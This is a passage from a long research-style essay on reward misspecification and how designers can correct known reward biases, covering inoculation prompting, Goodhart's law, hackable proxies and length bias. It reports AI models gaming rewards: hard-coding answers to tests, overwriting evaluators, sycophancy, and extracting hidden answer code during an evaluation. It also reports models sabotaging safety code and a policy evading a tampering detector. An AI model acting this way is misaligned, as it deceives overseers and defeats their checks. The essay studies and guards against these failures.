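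The slipped device resembles Finnveden's second case, because it is wrong at nearly every aim. But when the displacement is constant, a policy that always fires at 10 scores as well as one that reasons about the device. Reasoning about the scorer earns more only when the bias varies and the policy can tell how it varies. Human evaluators are like this, since their blind spots differ from task to task and a capable language model may be able to predict them. Neither the essay nor these replies report an experiment testing this.

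### People who learn that the feedback was wrong

Experiments on people show how much of a trained error a warning can undo. In the study by van Mastrigt and colleagues, the hidden reward zone was 4 degrees wide and started at each person's natural aim. It moved in steps of 1.5 degrees to a total of 7.5 degrees for a group of 20 people, and in steps of 2.5 degrees to a total of 25 degrees for a group of 28.

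After training, an experimenter told each participant that the invisible cursor had been slightly out of line with the hand for some participants, and asked them to explain this back. The experimenter then promised that the cursor would now be accurate for everyone, so they should reach straight for the target.

The warning removed about nine tenths of the large-shift group's median error, leaving 2.2 degrees, but only half of the small-shift group's, leaving 3.4. Afterwards, 82 per cent of the large-shift group said the feedback had been altered, and 75 per cent said they had aimed off target, towards the zone. They could stop doing this as soon as the experimenter asked. The remaining error did not differ significantly between the groups. Leaving out the four people who had drifted the wrong way raises the large-shift group's figure from 2.2 to 4.9 degrees.

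When people reached to two new targets, 15 degrees either side of the old one, the small-shift group erred in the trained direction at both, by 3.5 and 3.6 degrees. If their remaining error came merely from repeating a practised movement, they should have erred inwards from both sides, towards the old reach. Van Mastrigt and colleagues conclude that training had shifted people's sense of which movement leads to which place, or of where their hand or the target was.

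These figures leave out 16 people who said they had still aimed to one side. Nobody received hits or misses after the warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether informed people would have resisted further biased rewards.

### People who know how reliable each source is

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, warned people about unreliable feedback in advance and continued it throughout the task. They had 204 people choose repeatedly between paired slot machines, one of which paid out on 75 per cent of trials and the other on 25 per cent. Participants never saw the payouts. On each trial, one of three computer programs reported whether the chosen machine had paid, and a star rating showed how often that program's reports were true. The experimenters explained the ratings and tested people on them before the task began.

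The researchers then estimated how much each report changed people's choices. The second column below gives this weight as the change in the log-odds of repeating a choice. The last two columns give it as a share of the weight on truthful reports, first for the participants and then for an ideal observer.

| Source tells the truth | Weight | Participants | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.47 | 100% | 100% |
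| 75% of the time | 0.45 | 31% | 46% |
| 50% of the time | 0.23 | 16% | 0% |

The ideal observer in the table is a simplification, because it is given the two payout rates in advance. A truthful report of a payout is three times as likely from the better machine as from the worse one. The 75 per cent source reports a payout on 62.5 per cent of trials for the better machine and 37.5 per cent for the worse, a ratio of only 1.67. The weights are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 1.10 and 0.51.

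People therefore discounted the partly reliable source heavily but did not ignore the 50 per cent source, which was useless. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat their choice after a positive report from it than after a negative one. They may not have realised that a source that is wrong half the time carries no information, because the instructions did not state this explicitly.

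In a smaller study of 104 people, with one pair of machines per block instead of three, Vidal-Perez and colleagues found no learning from the 50 per cent source. They suggest that people find it harder to filter out useless feedback when they have more to keep track of.

People also discounted the two unreliable sources unevenly, learning from their positive reports but not detectably from their negative ones. A tendency to repeat earlier choices could explain part of this pattern, though simulations suggest it doesn't explain all of it.

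These participants had a good reason to use the warning, because their bonus depended on the true payouts rather than the reported ones. A learner that trains on the observed reward has no such incentive. The lies were also random, so they made the feedback noisier without shifting it systematically, and someone who trusted every source would still have favoured the better machine. Discounting makes sense for that kind of error. It would be useless on the slipped device, because halving the weight of every hit slows learning but leaves the scored target at 10.

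### Error feedback that people try to ignore

Some striking evidence that people can't ignore false feedback comes from experiments without rewards. In *Characteristics of Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation Revealed by Task-irrelevant Clamped Feedback* (Morehead, Taylor and colleagues, 2017), people reached for targets without seeing their hand. A cursor moved outwards with the hand but travelled 45 degrees to one side of the target, whatever direction the hand took. The experimenters told people that they couldn't control the cursor's direction, and that they should ignore it and reach straight for the target.

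After 240 reaches, participants' hands were going 15.5 degrees off target, on the opposite side from the cursor. The error was still 14.6 degrees on the first reaches without the cursor. Participants were surprised to learn that they had not been reaching straight to the target.

The experimenters told another group to hit the target with a cursor that followed the hand but was rotated by 45 degrees. Their reaches shifted by 42.3 degrees, but the shift fell to 12.3 degrees when the experimenters removed the cursor and asked them to aim straight. As with the hidden reward zone, people could stop the deliberate part of the correction when asked, but not the rest.

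In groups of ten, false errors that put the cursor between 7.5 and 95 degrees off target all produced similar shifts, while those of 135 or 175 degrees produced none. The effect seems to depend on the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. People with cerebellar degeneration shifted by about 5 degrees, compared with 12 for healthy people of the same age.

Morehead and colleagues attribute the shift to a sensory prediction error, the difference between where people expect to see the cursor and where it appears. The brain automatically corrects against the direction of this error. Hits and misses give no direction to correct against, and people move towards whatever earns hits. The error that remained despite a warning was also several times larger with the false cursor than with the hidden reward zone. The cursor experiments therefore don't show that people are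 equally unable to ignore a biased reward.

Rewards can affect how people respond to visual feedback. In *Rewarding imperfect motor performance reduces adaptive changes*, Van der Kooij and Overvliet (2016) rotated the visual feedback about hand position by 10 degrees without telling participants. Twenty people received only this feedback, and another twenty also earned points for their better attempts. After a rewarded attempt, the rewarded group corrected their aim less than the first group did after equally good attempts. By the end, however, both groups had adapted by about the same amount.

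### Asking for the behaviour that the reward favours

A warning after training may also have little effect on language models. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on conversations in which a user proposed a solution to a mathematics problem and the model praised it. The user was always right in these examples, but the model learned to agree with wrong solutions too. They then tried seven prompts at test time that warned the model that the user might be wrong, and even the best reduced this sycophancy only slightly.

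In inoculation prompting, the designer leaves the flawed training signal alone and changes the training prompts to ask for the behaviour that the signal reinforces. In this case, the prompt would state that the user's solution is correct. After training, she removes the added instruction. The model is meant to associate the unwanted behaviour with that instruction and not adopt it as a general habit.

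A simple version of the aiming task shows how this could work. Suppose the learner's aim is the sum of a default, which it uses with every prompt, and an adjustment, which it adds only when the prompt contains the note "aim wherever the device gives hits". The default starts at 0. Every training prompt contains the note, so each update changes the default and the adjustment by the same amount, until they add up to 10.

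| Aim with the note, before training | Default aim after training | True hit rate without the note |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5° | 0.29 |
| 5° | 2.5° | 0.47 |
| 8° | 1° | 0.53 |
| 10° | 0° | 0.55 |

Without the note, the default would move all the way to 10 and the true hit rate would fall to 0.04. The note best protects the default if the learner follows the note before training, because it then has nothing left to learn.

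This version of the task also shows that inoculation provides no information about where the intended target is. If the default starts at 4 degrees and the learner follows the note perfectly, the default is still 4 after training. The method preserves whatever the learner did before, which is useful if that was roughly right.

### How well inoculation works

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, so the tests involved no rewards.

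In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that cheated by hard-coding the expected answer to the one test shown in the prompt. They then checked the trained model's programs against hidden tests as well. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the original. The researchers suggest that the cheating programs still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

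In another experiment, Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had high scores, a pattern that was reversed in the test data. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost. For a model trained on rude but persuasive replies from Reddit, four of the five prompts made its replies less abusive than a warning added only after training did. In the sycophancy test, most prompts that told the model the user was right reduced sycophancy, usually with a small loss of mathematical accuracy.

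As the aiming example predicts, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to protect better against it, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, none of the prompts made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards. In the aiming example, a note that has no effect at first can still absorb half of the change, but if that were the explanation, an unrelated instruction should protect equally well. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions did much worse, so the content of the prompt must matter in some way that this measure does not capture.

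Small changes in wording can greatly affect how well inoculation works. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour on request, and one of these, Qwen 2.5, became more likely to follow other harmful instructions.

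A designer can't always find a prompt that brings out the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes tests with data that teach a model to give harmful advice on subjects such as medicine. The inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the harmful behaviour before training, perhaps because the models refused such requests. The researchers wrote ten variations of one prompt and got the strongest response by asking the model to play a villainous adviser.

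### Traits that remain after inoculation

A model that behaves well without the instruction may still have learned the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, October 2025) shows this for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They trained a model on insecure code, with an instruction in every training prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model rarely misbehaved without an instruction, but "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also brought it back to some extent.

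The last result is a problem for anyone deploying such a model, because an ordinary user might well ask for secure code. A designer would miss this problem if she tested an inoculated model only with neutral prompts, so she should also use prompts that resemble the training instruction or mention the training task.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the behaviour that earns the reward, so a prompt that permits cheating may also lead to more of it. Anthropic researchers tested such a prompt in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage code for safety research. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable,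 the model still cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The prompt limited what the model learned from cheating without making the reward more accurate.

### Recontextualization

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, called recontextualization. The model first answers a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The training program then attaches the answer to a more permissive prompt and reinforces the model as if it had answered that one.

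The strict prompt should reduce the number of cheating answers that earn reward. The model learns to associate any cheating that is still rewarded with the permissive prompt, much as in inoculation. The honest answers teach the model to behave well even when a prompt allows bad behavior.

According to the 2026 conference version of the paper, the method prevented models from learning four kinds of misbehaviour:

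- tailoring answers to the evaluation criteria at the expense of their quality
- writing special cases into code so that it passes incorrect tests
- overwriting the function that evaluates the code
- becoming sycophantic

The method still reduced this kind of behaviour when the test prompts encouraged it, but it can slow useful learning. In one comparison with GRPO and a strong monitor for misbehaviour, both the observed and the true reward ended up lower than with standard training.

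The update is no longer an ordinary policy gradient, because the answers occur with different frequencies than they would if the model gave them under the permissive prompt. The same mismatch arose when the designer relabelled the aims on the slipped device. Here it is partly deliberate, since the update is meant to make the model behave under the permissive prompt as it does under the strict one.

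Among the answers the model produces, the reward still favours the scored target. Suppose that under the strict prompt the learner's aims centre on 0, with a spread of 2 degrees, and that the aims the slipped device records as hits average 1.7 degrees. If the learner would otherwise aim near 10 degrees under the permissive prompt, learning from these hits lowers that aim towards the intended target. But if some of the learning carries over to the strict prompt, the aims under that prompt shift upwards, and the next round of hits comes from these higher aims. A designer using the method should therefore track the strict prompt's aims during training, using trusted checks instead of the device's own hits.

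## Known bias, reward misspecification and proxy objectives

Reward misspecification is any mismatch between the observed reward and the true reward that can change what a learner learns. It usually arises because the designer can't measure what she wants, so she optimises a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in, without knowing exactly how the two differ. With a displaced reward, she knows at least roughly how they differ. On the slipped device, recorded hits are a proxy for accurate shots, and one number, b, fully describes their error.

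This limits the damage from getting b wrong. If the designer assumes b is 10 when it is 12, the corrected learner settles at 2 degrees and hits the intended target with 49 per cent of its shots instead of 55, however long it trains.

But the limit holds only where the formula for the error holds. Suppose she measured b at aims between −20 and 20 degrees, and that beyond 60 degrees a reflection makes the device record nine shots in ten as hits. The corrected hit rate is then 0.9 there and only 0.55 at the intended target, so a learner that finds the reflection will move there and miss the target every time. A learner that tries only aims within a few degrees of its current one will never find it. If one shot in 10,000 goes beyond 60 degrees, a learner has a 1 per cent chance of finding it in 100 shots and is almost certain to find it in 100,000.

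### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of measures to stop working once people optimise them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, and a known correction helps with some more than others.

In the regressional form, the proxy is the true value plus noise, so choosing the highest score also favors options whose noise happened to raise their scores. If the true values and the noise both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. A designer who knows how noisy the scores are can make this adjustment with Bayes' rule, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat. The adjustment changes her choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, an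 option that scores 3, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5, has an expected true value of 2.4, so it is a better choice than the option that scored 4.

The distribution of the errors matters as well as their size. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), errors that follow a bell curve cause only a weak version of the problem. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values, higher scores go with lower true values among the highest-scoring options.

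In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the learner into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as with the reflection. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it was built for. A correction fitted to ordinary actions also fails in such a region, so the designer needs either new measurements or a rule that keeps the learner out. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats both the regressional and extremal forms as over-optimisation mistakes that should be avoidable.

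The causal form occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of answers as an example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, length predicts quality, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it better. A correction helps here if the designer measured it by changing the proxy herself, for example by padding some answers and seeing how much their scores rise. If she only observes which answers are long and which are good, she will wrongly conclude that padding improves them.

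In the adversarial form, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. A fixed correction offers little protection because the agent can adapt to it, much as the REALab learner trained against a tampering detector learned to evade the detector.

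A constant displacement doesn't fit neatly into any of the four forms, because its error isn't noise and follows the same formula at every aim, whether or not anyone is optimising. The four forms become relevant when the designer of the aiming task is wrong about b or about where the formula holds.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy can't make things worse. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under two reward functions, the pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

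J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The pair is unhackable if no such policies exist, so that a switch which improves the proxy never lowers the true return.

One example is a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot follows a fixed plan, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher than another on the proxy is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner gets 1 point from the first and 2 from the second.

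The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 in true reward. One that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also holds when the set is restricted to policies whose proxy return is close to the highest possible.

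The argument is simplest for policies that can choose a plan at random at the start and stick to it. Suppose two reward functions agree on the best and worst policies. Under either function, a mixture of the best and worst policies can match the return of any third policy. If the matching mixture chooses the best policy with 60 per cent probability under the first function but 40 per cent under the second, then a half-and-half mixture is worse than the third policy under the first function and better under the second. The two reward functions are therefore hackable unless the percentages agree for every policy, in which case both functions rank all policies in the same order.

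In the aiming task, a correction with exactly the right b makes the corrected reward equivalent to the true one. A correction that is 2 degrees off leaves the pair hackable, because the corrected reward is highest at an aim of 2 degrees and the true reward is highest at 0. Hackability doesn't distinguish this case from making no correction at all, even though the learner loses only 6 percentage points by following the corrected reward and 51 by following the uncorrected one.

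For reasons like this, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a better one should include a threshold for the true reward. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict. It takes into account even a policy that washes dishes badly but solves climate change, although a robot will not find such a policy while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

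If the learner chooses from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist. According to the original theorem, they always exist when at least two policies on the list behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version with a stronger condition. The stronger condition is needed because, with only two policies, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse their order or rank them equally, so no proxy can be unhackable in an interesting way.

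*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable when the only policies compared are a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired proxy. This limited guarantee is still useful to a designer who trusts the reference policy, because she knows that if the other policy scores higher on the repaired proxy, it is no worse than the reference policy.

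### Treating a written reward as evidence

A learner could also treat its reward with suspicion in situations the designer didn't have in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about the true one. They assume that she had a certain training environment in mind, and that she was more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

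P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

A larger β means that the learner assumes a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass. Her training map contains no lava, so she doesn't mention it. The robot would have behaved identically on that map whether lava was worth −10, 0 or 10 points, so it can't infer from her silence that lava is harmless.

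Uncertainty alone would not keep the robot out of the lava. If the three possible values of lava are equally likely, lava is worth 0 on average, and a robot that maximises its expected reward will drive through it to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning, which avoids actions that would be bad under some plausible rewards. In their simulations, the robot avoided lava even when the designer had given it no way to recognise lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some squares, and the robot went to a target on which they agreed.

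The same approach could protect a learner from the reflection beyond 60 degrees. If the learner knows that the designer fitted her correction between −20 and 20 degrees, it can treat high scores outside that range as uninformative and avoid those angles. But the method relies on the reward having worked in training. If the designer never noticed that the device had slipped, the learner would take the shots at 10 degrees as evidence of what she wants.

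### Offline learners that succeed with wrong rewards

A learner can sometimes do well even when its reward is completely wrong. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed record of earlier behaviour and can't try out its own actions. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took such records for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often performed much better than the behaviour in the records, and some outperformed policies trained on the true rewards. In ordinary training, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that reversing 70 per cent of the advantages eliminated nearly all of Hopper's return.

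Li and colleagues attribute the difference to two things. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that might lead outside the recorded data. The data is also lopsided, because recording stops when the robot falls, so only successful runs are long. A policy that stays within the data for as long as possible therefore keeps the robot upright, whatever the rewards are.

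In effect, the algorithm looks for the highest observed reward among policies that stay within the data. The reward hardly matters if all of those policies are good, but it has to rule out any bad ones. Collecting more varied data can therefore make an offline learner more vulnerable to a wrong reward, although it helps if the reward is right.

The aiming task has the same trade-off. Suppose an offline learner uses a large record of shots to pick the best aim, and never picks an aim outside the recorded range.

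| Recorded aims | Aim chosen with the slipped device | True hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2° to 2° | 2° | 0.49 |
| −5° to 5° | 5° | 0.29 |
| −15° to 15° | 10° | 0.04 |

With an accurate device, the learner would choose 0 in all three cases. But if the record contained only aims between 8 and 12, the learner would choose 8 even with an accurate device, and the true hit rate there is 10 per cent. Li and colleagues similarly warn that data biased against the user's intention can spoil the result even when the rewards are right.

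A good result from an offline learner is weak evidence that its reward, or a correction to that reward, is accurate. A recommended check is to train the same algorithm on deliberately wrong rewards. If it performs equally well, the good result is due to the data rather than the reward.

### Reward models that favour long answers

The best-studied known bias in language-model training is towards length. The reward models used in RLHF tend to favour longer answers regardless of quality, and policies learn to exploit this. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO training increased the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a test of chat quality from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

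The simplest model of the bias has one unknown number, like the displacement. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) writes it as:

observed reward = quality + ρ × length

To estimate ρ, a designer can score a fixed set of answers and fit the scores to a weighted sum of length and other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls the weight on length the reward model's reliance on length. The designer then multiplies this weight by each answer's length and subtracts the result from that answer's score. *CoLD* (2025) lists other methods, such as subtracting the average reward of answers with a similar length.

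Subtracting a length penalty from the score can easily overcorrect, because some longer answers contain useful detail. Suppose that scores rise by 1.5 points for every 100 tokens, and that 0.5 of this reflects useful detail. Subtracting the full 1.5 removes the bias towards padding but introduces a bias against detail. The designer needs trusted quality labels to find the 0.5.

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when training continues after a length correction. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran the training four times with each penalty.

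| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Share of open factual questions answered correctly | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a designer who used only tests of that kind would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which suggests the penalty was the cause.

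Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Under a length penalty, the policy can earn more reward by exploiting other traits that the reward model scores highly, such as confidence. Dropping expressions of doubt makes an answer sound more confident and also shortens it. However, they chose the penalties in advance instead of matching them to the reward model's measured reliance on length. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from too large a penalty, and a run with a matched penalty would help separate that effect from bias substitution.

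Length also correlates with other traits. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers judged them to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could encourage flattery, although their measure of sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO runs.

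They also re-examined an earlier correction that fits a smooth curve to reward against length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between the two from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general requests. But this figure pools answers to different requests. Among answers to the same request, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. A pooled correlation near zero can hide opposite biases, just as testing the slipped device at an aim of 5 finds no error.

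Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction has worked, even if it includes the true reward of every answer. They construct four starting policies and give them the same reward model, correction and test set, so that the test results are identical. After training, the correction has:

- improved the first policy without side effects
- improved the second but strengthened another bias
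- strengthened another bias in the third without improving it
- made the fourth worse without strengthening another bias

The test set can't distinguish them because each policy moves to different answers during training. To tell them apart, a designer has to examine the answers the policies produce after training, with and without the correction, using the true reward of those answers and a measure of every other bias that might have grown. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all this evidence.

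Some corrections seem to work better than a fixed penalty. The method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which rescales rewards within each group of answers, kept Qwen3-8B's average length at 1,178 tokens while its chat score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. But length and overall score can't show whether the policy also became more confident or more flattering.

### Unwanted traits that come with better answers

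Training can strengthen an unwanted trait even if the scorer has no bias towards it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show this in *Alignment Tampering* with a language model they trained to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you". About half its answers were good and mentioned AI, whether or not AI was relevant, while the rest were poor and didn't mention it.

Another language model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79 per cent of the time. But the good answers were the ones that mentioned AI, so in 41 per cent of the training comparisons the winner mentioned it and the loser did not, while the reverse occurred in only 0.1 per cent. Human judges produced a similar imbalance, 36 per cent against 1.3 per cent.

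The researchers then trained the policy on these comparisons with two standard methods, PPO and direct preference optimisation. On a general set of prompts, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19 to 100 per cent. They got similar results with more worrying traits, such as sexism, brand promotion and a drive for self-preservation, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from 16 answers made all nine traits they tested more common.

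Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Four reward models from other developers all gave higher scores to answers without the keyword when the content was similar, yet selecting the answers they scored highest still made the keyword more common. These reward models were correctly giving better answers higher scores. Selection did not make the keyword more common when answers with and without it were about equally good, but when the answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better, selecting the best of 16 raised their share from 11 to 33 per cent.

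Even a designer who knows about the trait can't fix this by adjusting the reward alone. Suppose a good answer with the keyword scores 5 points and a poor one without it scores 3. The good answer still scores higher if she subtracts 1 point for the keyword, but the poor one does if she subtracts 3. The learner needs to produce good answers without the keyword before any reward can reinforce them.

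Hahm and colleagues found a similar trade-off in three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns. The policy trained with one of them came to mention AI in every answer and won more than 90 per cent of comparisons with its original version. The other two reward models limited the keyword to at most 59 and 67 per cent of answers, but their policies won only 64 and 70 per cent of comparisons. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model also eventually suppressed the keyword, but quality again improved more slowly.

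"Alignment tampering" can happen without any intent on the policy's part, despite its name. Hahm and colleagues built their policy to produce two kinds of answer, and they leave open whether the same connection between quality and an unwanted trait arises in ordinary training.

### One evaluation with three results

The choice of what to score can matter as much when testing a finished model as when training one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

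METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
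| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually uses the first method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this method puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the attempts as successes would multiply the result by more than 20.

None of the three methods shows how the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with solutions it never produced. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities were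 not far beyond those of other leading models.

METR would need to repeat the tasks with the loopholes closed, because a correction for known bias would not supply the missing information about attempts that never took place. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the same model could get a different result with a different prompt.

### When to stop optimising

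The clearest sign that training should stop is that the observed reward keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall. On the slipped device, both hit rates rise as a learner moves its aim from −5 to 0. From 0 to 10, the observed rate keeps rising while the true rate falls. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the same pattern, in which the true reward collapsed suddenly. The designer should therefore check trusted labels often during training and save earlier versions of the policy, so that she can return to one from before the decline.

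Someone who knows the bias b can also stop training when the observed reward is too high for the intended behaviour. A learner that aims at 0 should get about 40 hits in 1,000 shots, give or take 6. If it gets 65, it is probably aiming about one degree too high. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, a model that ignored nationality could not average more than 0.4, so a higher average was a warning that the model was using nationality.

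Another reason to stop training is that the policy has moved beyond the range in which the designer measured the bias. On the slipped device, this means aims outside −20 to 20 degrees. With a length correction, it means answers much shorter or longer than those she used to fit the correction. She can resume training once she has measured the bias in the new range.

Changes in traits that the correction didn't target are also a warning sign. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing a corrected reward on at least two starting models of different origins. One way to look for these changes before a full training run, which takes little compute, is to generate many answers, keep those with the highest corrected reward, and see how they differ from the rest.

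The designer should also stop if her evidence of progress depends on how she scores disputed cases. If a new version of the policy beats the old one only when suspected cheating counts as success, she can't tell whether training has improved it. Inoculation prompting may limit how far cheating generalizes, but it doesn't make these scores more informative.

A fall in detected cheating is not necessarily a reason to continue training. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. A designer should therefore keep at least one detector out of the reward and use it only to decide whether to continue training. Otherwise training may teach the policy to evade the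 detector, as happened in REALab.
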